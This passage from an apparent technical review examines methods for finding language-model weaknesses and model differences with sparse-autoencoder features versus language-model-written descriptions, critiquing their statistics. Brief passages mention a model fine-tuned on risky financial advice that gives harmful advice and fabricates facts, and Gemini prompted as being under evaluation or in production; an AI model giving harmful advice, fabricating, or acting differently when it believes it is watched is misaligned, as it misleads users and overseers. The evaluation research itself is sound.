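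The most prominent finding from Bohacek and colleagues is that models do well on sycophantic concepts and badly on their opposites, such as rejecting requests. But $m_i$ measures whether the model answered a benchmark question correctly. The ten benchmarks contain mathematics problems, reading tasks and questions about stereotypes, and none is a collection of requests that a model should refuse. A low score for the refusal feature therefore means that Llama did badly on questions that happened to activate the feature. Those may be awkward questions about social groups, with no requests to refuse. A direct test would need a set of inappropriate requests and a judge to mark the refusals.

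### Features active on few questions, and hard benchmarks

If we assume that the invented features A and B from the ranking example activate equally on every prompt that has them, A scores 0.70 because the model fails on 30% of A's 400 prompts, and B scores 0 because the model fails on all of B's five prompts. The formula would therefore count the rare feature B as a model gap but not A, although A accounts for 80 surplus failures.

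A feature active on only three questions also scores 0 if the model fails all three, and in a dictionary of 65,536 features, some of these zeros will occur by chance. For three of the other models, Bohacek and colleagues limit their examples to features active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions. They don't describe a similar filter for the main Llama results.

Giving every benchmark equal weight also means that a single question can halve a feature's score. Suppose a feature is active on 500 questions in one benchmark, where the model gets 90% right, and on one question in another, which the model gets wrong. Its final score is the average of 0.90 and 0, or 0.45.

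Hard questions can also lower a feature's score. Llama gets 42.7% of MATH right, so a feature that occurs only in MATH and is unrelated to the failures would score about 0.43. A similarly unrelated feature that occurs only in a benchmark Llama gets 85% right would score about 0.85. The 2026 revision of the work acknowledges this "hard-question confound" and leaves it to future research. Subtracting the model's average on each benchmark before averaging across benchmarks would remove differences in difficulty between benchmarks, but not between questions within one.

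### Robustness checks

Bohacek and colleagues reran the Llama analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions, and the model-gap scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. This shows that the overall results don't depend on a handful of questions, but it can't reveal that a rare feature's score is unreliable. If a feature has only three questions and the model failed all of them, its score stays at 0 in every rerun that keeps at least one. Fewer than 1% of reruns drop all three, which leaves the score undefined. Testing the same features on new questions would be more informative.

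In another check, removing the 100 questions most closely tied to the 100 best features lowered the median score by 0.6%, and removing those tied to the 100 worst features raised it by 1.3%. The directions of these changes are almost guaranteed, since leaving out questions that a model gets wrong raises its average.

Bohacek and colleagues also ran the questions through Gemma 2 2B and its SAE to get features, while still scoring Llama's answers. The distribution of scores had a similar shape, and the best features for both SAEs included legal texts and code. The worst features for the Llama SAE were "mathematical differentiation operators" and explanations of how long things take. The worst for the Gemma SAE were numerical values and "dates and numeric sequences". These pairs are hand-picked, and some match only roughly. The paper doesn't report how often the two SAEs pick out the same questions,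 which would measure agreement better than the shape of a distribution.

Still, some weaknesses recur. Time-related words were also among the worst features for Qwen3-4B, and dates were among its worst on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Time is therefore the best-supported weakness on the list, though the cause could be the kind of question that contains dates. A model that answers 1847 instead of 1848 gets no credit, while many other questions accept a wider range of answers.

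### Comparison with other tools for finding weaknesses

The appendices compare Competency Gaps with two other tools for finding a model's weaknesses. Garak probes a model for vulnerabilities, such as repeating text endlessly or accepting false claims. AutoDetect uses three language-model agents to divide a skill into parts, write questions that get harder where the model struggles, and grade the answers. Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro match each tool's categories to SAE features, then checked which categories the SAE method also marked as gaps.

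| Other tool | Model | Gaps the other tool found | Of these, found by the SAE method | Other categories the SAE method marked as gaps | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 of 11 |
| garak | Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 9 | 2 | 11 of 11 |
| AutoDetect | Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 42 | 73 | 115 of 116 |
| AutoDetect | Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 43 | 73 | 116 of 116 |

The paper presents the fourth column as agreement with the other tools and the fifth as gaps that those tools missed. But the last column, which adds the two, shows that the SAE method marked nearly every category as a gap. A method that marks nearly everything will recover most of the other tools' findings even if it is inaccurate, so these comparisons provide almost no evidence of its accuracy.

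The matching procedure probably explains much of this. A category can count as a gap even if only some of its matched features are gaps, and the appendix reports more than 10,000 gaps for Gemma, whose dictionary has about 16,000 features. If 60% of features are gaps, a random set of five contains at least one gap 99% of the time. The count is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a gap. For most of its features, Gemma would have to fail nearly every question on which the feature is active, although several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and guessing alone earns some points. Either most of these features are active on very few questions, or the comparison used a looser threshold than the main text describes.

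The researchers also ran EvalTree, which sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills and marks branches with low accuracy. On MATH, the first weakness it identified in the DeepSeek-trained Llama was using Vieta's formulas to study the roots of polynomials. For the same model, the weakest features found by the SAE method were boxed numerical answers, multi-digit numbers and blocks of C# code. The EvalTree description is much easier to turn into new test questions, because multi-digit numbers appear in much of mathematics and a model could fail those questions for many reasons.

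### What the benchmarks leave out

The other half of Competency Gaps measures how well a benchmark covers each feature, which doesn't require failure labels. The score is the feature's total activation in the benchmark divided by the average total across all features, so 1 means average coverage. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 of the Llama features. The best-covered features included discussions of English football and a marker for the start of a new conversation.

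Some of these findings are easy to verify. In MMLU, features for Cuba and invasions almost never occurred together, and neither did features for historical events and the Middle East. Bohacek and colleagues searched the benchmark by keyword, read through it, and found no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, had little coverage of compilers or computer security, and none of its twelve code repositories is a compiler or security project.

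The comparison with Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a language model to judge whether each question requires qualities such as creativity or domain knowledge, went less well. On three benchmarks (the mathematics set GSM8K, the bias test BBQ and the summarisation test Vectara), the model judged that at most 1% of questions required creativity. Yet the features that Gemini matched to creativity had the highest average coverage of the seven qualities. The two measures can differ because a question can activate a storytelling feature without requiring creativity.

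Coverage also affects the scores for model gaps. Features about the assistant's own conduct, such as keeping professional boundaries in a role-play, had some of the lowest coverage, so their scores tend to rest on little evidence. These features make up much of the claimed weakness in refusing requests.

Low coverage doesn't always matter, because many features aren't relevant to a given benchmark. A judge model rated only 4.9% of the Llama features as relevant to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and 34.5% as relevant to Vectara.

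Another analysis used the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and labeled each comparison by whether Llama won. The researchers pooled activations over both the prompt and the answer, so a low-scoring feature can describe a losing answer instead of a difficult prompt. One of the lowest-scoring features described an assistant breaking a complex topic into basic concepts, which sounds like a style of answer that voters disliked.

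### Comparing two models word by word

BehaviorBox measures performance by the probability a model gives to each word of existing text, so it needs no benchmark. Its data are about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers.

Tjuatja and Neubig train an SAE on vectors that combine a word's 768-dimensional embedding with the two models' probabilities. The SAE has 3,000 features, about 50 of which are active per word. Without scaling, the two probabilities would hardly affect the reconstruction error, so the researchers increase them until they account for 70% of the vector's magnitude.

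That setting is a trade-off. In a smaller trial, a weight of 90% left 60.5% of the features permanently inactive, compared with 4.5% at 70%. At very high weights, many of the remaining features also grouped words only by the gap in probability, with no shared meaning. Such a feature could only be named "words that model A predicts better", which restates the label.

The remaining steps resemble the procedure for other SAE features:

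1. Collect up to 50 words on which the feature is most active, and drop features with fewer than ten.
2. Keep the feature only if the median gap between the models is more than 0.1 in probability, or more than 1 in log-probability (a factor of about 2.7).
3. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the group and check the name, then correct the names by hand.

The researchers first used a t-test in step 2 but abandoned it because some features showed a significant difference in the average even though the model with the better average was not consistently better across words. The median thresholds removed most features for which neither model did better on at least 70% of the words.

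The comparison covers versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models. The table lists each model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text (lower is better), and the number of features on which each model was better.

| Models compared | Perplexity | Features favouring the first | Features favouring the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and 13B | 9.9 and 8.8 | 5 | 8 |
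| OLMo 7B and 13B | 9.8 and 8.8 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 7B and its chat version | 9.9 and 13.9 | 9 | 17 |
| OLMo 7B and its chat-trained version | 9.8 and 12.8 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 7B and OLMo 7B | 9.9 and 9.8 | 29 | 16 |
| Llama 13B and OLMo 13B | 8.8 and 8.8 | 19 | 17 |

The larger models were better at unusual text, such as vernacular speech and archaic spelling. The 13B OLMo model gave the misspelling "wood" for "would" nearly five times the probability that the smaller one did. The Llama chat model predicts text much worse than its base model overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features, including "were" after "if you" and commas before a form of address. The two 7B models from different families have nearly equal perplexity, but more features separate them than any other pair, so models with similar averages can still have many differences that cancel out.

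Counting features makes some of these differences look more interesting than they are. Of the 29 features on which Llama 7B beat OLMo 7B, 14 describe tabs. The two families split text into tokens differently, and the method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, so part of the gap may come from how each model handles whitespace. Of the 17 features on which OLMo 13B beat Llama 13B, four describe the same folder name in files for Gradle, a tool for building software. Others describe something from a single work, such as a character called the "Very Young Man".

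After naming a feature, Tjuatja and Neubig also removed the words that didn't fit the name and recalculated the gap in probability between the two models. For a Llama 13B feature named as descriptions of landscapes, the new gap was only 0.003, far below the original threshold. Most of the original gap came from words that the name didn't describe.

To check whether the features predict anything beyond this text, they had Llama 13B and OLMo 13B write freely and compared 500 passages from each. For eight strings that appeared in the features, such as tabs and "https", they tested whether the model that predicted the string better also produced it more often. The difference was significant for six. A seventh, "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), appeared in none of the passages, but in a sample of 5,000 it occurred 20 times in Llama's text and never in OLMo's.

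This is better evidence than Bohacek and colleagues offer for most of their gaps, because it tests predictions on new text. But producing more tabs isn't a failure, and a low probability for a word in an old book seldom matters to users. BehaviorBox's main strength is that it uses a second model. If a passage is hard for both models, the gap between them is small, which removes much of the hard-question problem. Competency Gaps could do the same by replacing $m_i$ with the difference between two models' scores on the same question. This would show where one model is weaker than a comparable one, but it would miss weaknesses they share.

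### What to do next with one weak feature

The most useful next step is usually to read the questions on which the feature is active. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 on 300 sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. GPT-2 got 79.7% right. The feature that best separated the 61 failures from the successes was active on 42 failures and only 3 successes, although its published name was about cryptographic keys.

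GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93%) in which the object that changed hands was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255 (7%). The generator picked the objects at random, so the gap is good evidence that the phrase itself causes the failures. None of the prompts were about encryption, so the failures are not evidence that GPT-2 struggles with encryption. The hypothesis that GPT-2 fails this task more often when the object is "the keys" can be stated without the SAE.

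The next step is to read the wrong answers, because the test accepted only the right name as the first word of the reply. The model may have continued "gave the keys to" with a phrase such as "the driver", in which case the test is partly responsible for the failures.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also removed the feature's contribution from the model's activations, and accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature identified the failures well, but removing it didn't fix them. The wording effect was much more stable than the feature that revealed it. When they generated new prompts from five different seeds, the failure rate on the keys prompts stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first for only one seed.

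Bohacek and colleagues ran a similar test on a feature for foreign languages and names, which had a low score for Qwen3-4B. They wrote a logic puzzle about two unnamed people and a second version that called them Omar and Mahmoud, then ran each version ten times. The model was right in 80% of runs without names and 30% with them.

This is the right kind of test, but it is small. If the names made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still turn up about 7% of the time, and all twenty runs used the same puzzle. The comparison also can't separate the effect of foreign names from the effect of having any names, because the other version has none. Adding a version with names like John and Peter would separate the two, and testing fifty different puzzles would show whether the result holds beyond this one.

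For multiple-choice benchmarks, the effect of the format needs checking. One of Llama's best features in the Competency Gaps analysis was legal reasoning "in multiple choice questions", and that result may owe as much to the format as to the law. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ran eight multiple-choice datasets through two small Gemma 3 models, showing each question in three prompt formats and with the answers in four orders. A feature whose activation depends on whether the correct answer is labelled A, or on how the prompt ends, is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know.

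They then kept only features with low scores on four such controls, at least 100 active examples in one setting and supporting evidence from two or more datasets. Of the features that an earlier method for predicting errors had selected, 95.5% failed the controls. The test is somewhat harsh because the controls rank features against one another. If the four rankings were unrelated, more than half of all features would fail even in a single setting. A tester can easily use the simplest part of the method by shuffling the answers, changing the prompt format and checking whether the model still fails on the same questions.

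The top features don't always suggest why a model fails. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a Qwen model that operates websites and sometimes refers to page elements that don't exist. The ten features that differed most between these errors and valid actions gave no readable explanation, perhaps because the SAE had learned from ordinary text. The analysis covered only the point where the model starts to name an element, and interpreted each feature by the output words it promotes. A fairer test of whether the features can tag inputs would pool them over the web page and the instructions, and include reading the pages on which each feature is active.

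## Comparing two datasets: features against descriptions written by a language model

Once an analyst has sorted prompts into failures and successes, searching for hypotheses is a form of dataset diffing, which means finding properties that are more common in one collection of texts than in another. Dataset diffing can also compare a new model's answers with its predecessor's, or one model's answers under two system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). The main alternative to using SAE features is to have a language model read texts from both collections and describe the difference.

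| Comparison | First dataset | Second dataset | Texts come in pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing and passing inputs | prompts the model got wrong | prompts it got right | no |
| Old and new model | the old model's answers | the new model's answers to the same prompts | yes |
| Two prompt settings | answers with a system prompt | answers to the same requests without it | yes |

Comparing two datasets is easier when they contain paired answers to the same prompts. The two answers in a pair share a topic, so most of the differences between them come from the models. Prompts that a model fails can also differ from those it passes in topic, length and difficulty. Most of the experiments below use pairs, which limits what they can show about failing inputs.

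### Counting features on both sides

Jiang and colleagues rank features by how much their frequency differs between the two datasets. A language model then renames the top 200 and merges them into at most ten hypotheses. Next, a judge model checks every text against every hypothesis, and the researchers keep a hypothesis if its property is more common in the expected dataset by more than 1 percentage point.

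With more than two datasets, the frequency difference is the share of the target dataset that has a property minus the highest share in any other dataset. A feature active on 50% of one model's answers, 30% of a second model's and 5% of everyone else's scores 20 points for the first model. A property ranks high only if it is much more common in the target than in every other dataset.

The judge also allows a fair comparison with other methods, because it can check any hypothesis stated in words, whichever method produced it. However, it checks hypotheses on the same texts that the search used, so the differences it confirms may be somewhat too large.

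Another way to compare two models is to train one dictionary on the activations of both and look for features that only one model has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this can produce false positives. Further training can rotate a feature's direction, and current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. The reader design avoids this problem because the same model and dictionary process both datasets.

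### Asking a language model what differs

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* set the pattern in 2022 for having a language model write the descriptions. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, so it was given five texts from each group per request and asked how the second group differed. Thirty requests with different texts, each answered twice, produced 60 candidate descriptions. To check a candidate, a second model was given one text from each group and asked whether the first had more of the stated property, then asked again with the order swapped. The method repeated this for 400 random pairs per candidate and output the five best candidates.

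They tested this on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class, and counted how often one of the five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as the human one.

| System | Tasks solved, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no checking | 4 |
| the same, with checking | 17 |
| the same, also trained on 302 example hypotheses | 33 |
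| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, trained and checked | 41 |

Checking alone quadrupled the yield of a weak proposer. The method also found faults in models. For example, classifiers trained on one collection of text messages treated every hyperlink as spam.

The weak point of having a language model write the descriptions is the small sample it reads. Feature A, the invented date feature, is active on 12% of the failing prompts, and the model needs to see about two such prompts to notice a pattern. A random sample of five failing prompts has only an 11% chance of including at least two, while a sample of twenty has a 71% chance. Drawing many different samples helps, and so did a step in which the researchers picked the texts most typical of each group. Counting features avoids this problem because the count covers every text.

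In a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added the analyst's goal to the request. They measured a hypothesis by its "validity", the share of texts with the property in one collection minus the share in the other, which is the frequency difference again. They used half of each collection to search for hypotheses and the other half to test them.

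To test whether the goal helped, they wrote 300 artificial problems in which the collections differed in two ways, only one of them relevant to the goal. For example, one collection might be English texts, mostly about sport, and the other French texts, mostly about art, with the goal of finding the difference in topic. The version with the goal was right 12% more often than the version without it, and on real problems it proposed relevant hypotheses 31% more often.

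A goal also makes it possible to reject descriptions that only restate how the two collections were divided. If the collections are essays with high and low marks, "achieves higher scores" is perfectly valid but useless to someone who wants to know about style. Zhong and colleagues caution that their system finds correlations rather than causes.

Later versions compare models by their answers. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for "vibes", or axes such as "formal to friendly" on which two models' answers differ. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes. Two judge models then compare each pair on each axis twice, once with the answers in each order. If a judge's choice changes with the order, that judge's result counts as a tie.

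VibeCheck drops axes on which the judges seldom agree or the models hardly differ. It then prompts GPT-4o for new axes to explain the pairs that the remaining axes assign to the wrong model. In a comparison that included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the resulting axes identified which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy. They predicted which answer people preferred with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

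Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck against a list of ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human answers, drawn from an earlier project in which 200 people compared the two. VibeCheck found most of the differences but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, because GPT models share the weakness. This matters for finding failures, since a proposer can't report a false statement as an error if it fails to detect that it is false.

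*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses the same propose-and-check pattern to find unplanned effects of deliberate changes to a model. For each context, or group of prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and states one difference, which then has to hold on other prompts from the same context. A second test on the remaining contexts checks whether the difference is general or tied to one kind of prompt.

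### Known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tested their feature procedure on datasets whose differences they already knew. Some tests compared film descriptions from a single genre with descriptions from outside it, and others compared chat responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones with the originals. GPT-5 graded how well each method's output matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same).

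| | Top five features | GPT-5, given both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tones | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The features got five attempts at each difference and GPT-5 got one sentence, so the near-tie on tones overstates how well the features did. For two modest datasets with one obvious difference, asking a strong language model works at least as well. Features from SAEs trained on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B recovered some differences but scored notably worse, and an SAE with 16,000 features did worse than one with 65,000.

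### What sets Grok-4 apart

The harder tests had no known answer. Jiang and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from ten leading models of 2025. They compared each of Grok-4 (from xAI), GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI's open model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the other nine. They also compared LLaVA-Next, a model trained to handle images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it was built on. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems under three conditions: with a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated, with one stating that it was in production, and with neither.

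The rival method came in two versions, both based on VibeCheck. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between answers to the same prompt. In one version, Gemini then summarised the lists in batches. In the other, an algorithm sorted all the listed differences into ten clusters, and Gemini described each cluster from its five most central members. Every method could produce at most ten hypotheses per comparison.

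The table gives the largest difference the judge confirmed for each method, in percentage points. In the first three rows, this difference is the lead over the closest of the nine other models.

| Target | Features | Model's lists, summarised | Model's lists, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
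| "In production" prompt | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| "Under evaluation" prompt | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

Features came first in every row, though the clustered version was close behind in four of the six. The gap is wider in the average over all of a method's hypotheses, which is the comparison Jiang and colleagues emphasise. For Grok-4, the four confirmed feature hypotheses average 33 points, the five from clustering 15 and the three from summaries 11.

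The main finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than the other nine models. One prompt was a puzzle about eggs going in and out of a carton, but its question was how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket in the puzzle and worked through two readings. Its lead is 20 points when the hypothesis is worded as clarifying ambiguities and 46 points when it is worded as explicitly asking the user for more context.

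Wording probably also explains part of the features' advantage. The clustered version also produced a hypothesis that covered how Grok-4 handles ambiguity, but only as part of a long sentence about a conversational, playful, user-centred approach that anticipates what the user wants. An answer has to meet several conditions at once to fit that sentence, and the judge was told to answer "no" when unsure. The hypothesis scored 17.8 points and might have scored much higher if it had been split into its parts.

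The features also revealed garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers (35.4 points more than in the next model), which neither language model method listed. The garbling may come from how the text was stored rather than from the model, but readers tend to skim over such details.

For LLaVA-Next, the situation was reversed. The summarised lists included flawed reasoning (5.3 points) and factual errors (2.3 points). The feature hypotheses covered appeals to common knowledge (15.9 points, the largest difference), a sarcastic attitude, disclaimers and stray characters. But a developer who wants to know what the extra training damaged would learn more from the flawed reasoning and the factual errors.

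Jiang and colleagues also measured what share of each method's hypotheses the judge confirmed, and what share of the target's answers at least one hypothesis distinguished. Features did better on both measures when one model was compared with nine others. In the comparisons between two datasets, the judge confirmed a similar share of hypotheses from each method, and the features' hypotheses covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers.

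### Token costs

Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that each method used to produce its hypotheses.

| Comparison | Features | Summarised | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Two system prompts against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

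The saving is seven- to eightfold in the first row and about twofold in the other two. The difference arises because stored feature vectors can be reused in every comparison, while the language model has to reread the answers each time the target changes. Reuse would also help an analyst who compares the same prompts under several failure labels or for several failing models.

These figures exclude the judge, which every method needs to check its hypotheses. Checking ten hypotheses about one target, each on 10,000 answers averaging about 240 tokens, means reading about 24 million tokens. Checking on a sample takes fewer tokens and is usually enough for differences of 20 points. But for anyone who checks hypotheses thoroughly, the saving will be a smaller share of the total than the table suggests.

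### Trends across five OpenAI models

Stored features also make it easy to look for trends. Jiang and colleagues collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to 1,000 chat prompts, and kept the features that became more frequent with every release. They ranked these by their total increase in frequency, renamed the top 50 and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses.

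Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs. Starting with GPT-4.1, the models offered further help tailored to the user's question. Hyphenated compound terms and list-like layouts also became more common.

A steady rise in a feature's frequency over five models is weaker evidence of a real trend than it looks, because there are 65,536 features to choose from. If a feature's true frequency never changed, noise would still put its five measured values in rising order one time in 120, so up to about 550 features could show false trends. Ranking features by the size of the rise and having a judge check the top hypotheses removes most of the false trends.

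They also looked for links between prompts and answers that grew stronger over time. About 70 pairs of features passed their filters, and they picked one largely because it interested them. It suggested that newer models, when asked to play a character, increasingly describe objects as if they were alive. To test this, they wrote 185 new role-play prompts with GPT-4o and had a judge mark the answers. The trend held up, and GPT-5 did this almost every time. This is a better test than the others in this set because the new prompts played no part in the search.

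### The February 2026 comparison

Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline and different measures. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the feature approach, co-wrote both papers.

Their first objection is to the frequency difference as a measure of quality. They split it into two parts. A hypothesis's frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the stated behaviour in one answer more than in the other. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour is on the predicted side. If the judge picks a side for each pair, the frequency difference becomes

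$$\text{difference} = f \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a rare but reliable behaviour from a hypothesis that is nearly useless for telling the models apart. VibeCheck's score for an axis has the same weakness, because it averages the same kind of judgement.

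They therefore use three criteria:

- **Generalisation:** frequency and accuracy on 500 prompts that played no part in the search.
- **Interestingness:** how valuable the difference would be if true, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Abstraction:** whether the hypothesis concerns single tokens (1) or general behaviour (5). The ideal lies somewhere between "uses '|' more often" and "produces better responses".

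The researchers average three language models' ratings on the last two criteria. They also report an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the texts they came from.

Their language model method starts like the one above. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They improve the steps that follow. They replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" land in the same cluster. The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters from the data. Gemini then turns each cluster into one short, testable hypothesis, which takes the direction (A or B) of most differences in the cluster. They discard clusters whose majority is under 65%.

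Kempf and colleagues also improved the feature method. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader model only the answers, but the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. Kempf and colleagues gave the reader model both the prompt and the answer, then pooled over the answer's tokens. They also raised the number of feature hypotheses from 10 to 40.

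They ran both methods on three pairs of models.

Both methods compared Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice, and both found that the retrained model gives harmful advice. The description written by a language model ("unethical, dangerous, or harmful") was right every time but applied to only 3.4% of prompts, or 17 of the 500. The description based on features was longer and covered advice that goes against best practice and sounds oversimplified or overconfident. It was right 96.5% of the time and applied to 17.2% of prompts, so the features gave the more useful hypothesis on this point.

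But only the language model method found the most visible change, that the retrained model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A dictionary has features for what a text contains but may have none for its length, and such a large difference in length also distorts the feature counts. The language model method also found that the retrained model makes things up. This description applied to 39.1% of prompts and was right 71.3% of the time.

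**Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman.** Neither method found the assumption. Both found shorter, poorer answers, which were side effects of the training. The researchers then checked whether the assumption showed up in the answers at all. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender, so the researchers drew 200 answers to each of these from both models. The assumption appeared in under 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference. The same held for 513 better-suited prompts selected from nearly 20,000.

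No method that only reads texts can find a difference that isn't in them. The check also showed that a judge can be unreliable on subtle properties. The judge marked one answer that advised modest dress "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and another with the same words as neutral.

Both methods found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the older version. The language model's description mentioned tables that present organised information, while the hypothesis from the features was that the preview used more pipe and hyphen characters in table syntax. A text search confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Only the features explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, which a text search also confirmed (from 5.2% to 11.1%).

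Overall, the two methods were close on generalisation and interestingness and clearly apart on abstraction.

| Average over a method's hypotheses | Language model | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen (1–5) | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, Gemma (1–5) | 4.17 | 2.71 |
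| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The language model's hypotheses also had a higher acceptance rate in most cases. The features' lead in frequency on Gemma is based on only 15 hypotheses.

The interestingness ratings deserve little weight. For Qwen, the raters gave 2.67 to the statement that the model provides unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. They gave 4.33 to a feature hypothesis that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harm. The second is the same discovery with an irrelevant detail about grammar added, so a practitioner would surely prefer the first.

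Kempf and colleagues also tried a third method, which finds the tokens where the two models' predicted probabilities differ most and then samples each model's continuations from there. It mostly found formatting differences. They suspect that any method that works token by token will struggle to produce abstract hypotheses.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The papers seem to contradict each other. Features did better than the language model's descriptions in one paper and equally well in the other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the papers' set-ups.

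| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets compared | one model against nine, and two at a time | two at a time |
| What the reader model sees | the answer | the prompt and the answer |
| How the rival groups its differences | batch summaries, or exactly ten clusters | as many clusters as the data contain, minus mixed ones |
| Hypotheses from features | up to 10 | 40 |
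| How the judge decides | marks each answer on its own | picks the answer that shows the behaviour more |
| Texts for the final test | the ones used in the search | 500 new prompts |

When an algorithm has to sort thousands of differences into ten clusters, each cluster mixes several unrelated differences, and its description becomes a list of traits like the one for Grok-4. The February baseline avoids this problem. Features also had their clearest advantage in the comparisons of one model with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues didn't repeat. When comparing two models at a time, as both papers did, Jiang and colleagues also found the methods roughly level on confirmed hypotheses and coverage. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that features have an advantage when there are many datasets to compare at once.

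Comparing datasets with SAE features probably still takes less computation than the rival method of Kempf and colleagues. They report no token counts, but their method still has a language model compare the answers to every prompt, which is the step that takes the most computation. However, a twofold saving rarely justifies running a 70-billion-parameter reader model with an SAE just to compare two models once.

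Both papers agree that features give narrower hypotheses than a language model's descriptions do. Jiang and colleagues call this granularity and count it as a strength. They contrast the feature "asks a clarifying question" with the language model's "flawed reasoning". Kempf and colleagues measure the same property but present the language model's more abstract descriptions as more useful for describing behaviour. Neither level is better in general. Narrow hypotheses can be easier to check, since a line of code can count pipe characters correctly. "Flawed reasoning" matters more to users, but the judge has to solve the problem itself to check for it.

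Neither comparison measures how many real differences each method missed, except for differences the researchers had planted. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, to propose differences. Newer models should write better lists of differences and better feature names, so it isn't obvious which method would gain more from them. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still relies on the February result for its conclusion that language models match the features on many measures and describe behaviour at a more abstract level.

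### From model outputs to failing inputs

None of these head-to-head tests compared failing with passing prompts. Zhong and colleagues' collection of 675 problems included some that compared inputs a model got right with inputs it got wrong. Their system found some error patterns, but they did not compare it with a feature method.

The language model methods from VibeCheck onwards need pairs, because the proposer compares two answers to the same prompt. Failing prompts don't come paired with passing ones, but an analyst can match each failing prompt with the most similar passing one, using dense embeddings. The proposer then has to explain why the model got only one of two prompts on the same subject right. Without matching, the analyst has to use the 2022 design, which gives the proposer a mixed sample from each group. Features don't need pairs, but differences in length and topic can affect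 the comparison when the prompts are unmatched.

Abstract descriptions are also riskier for inputs than for outputs. "Gives shorter answers" is a good hypothesis about outputs, but an abstract description of failing prompts is often "asks a harder question", which restates the failure. Telling the language model the goal should help, especially if the instructions rule out descriptions that someone could apply only after seeing the tested model's answer. SAE features are less likely to restate the failure, since the SAE is trained without the failure labels, but they may correspond to something as narrow as a punctuation mark.

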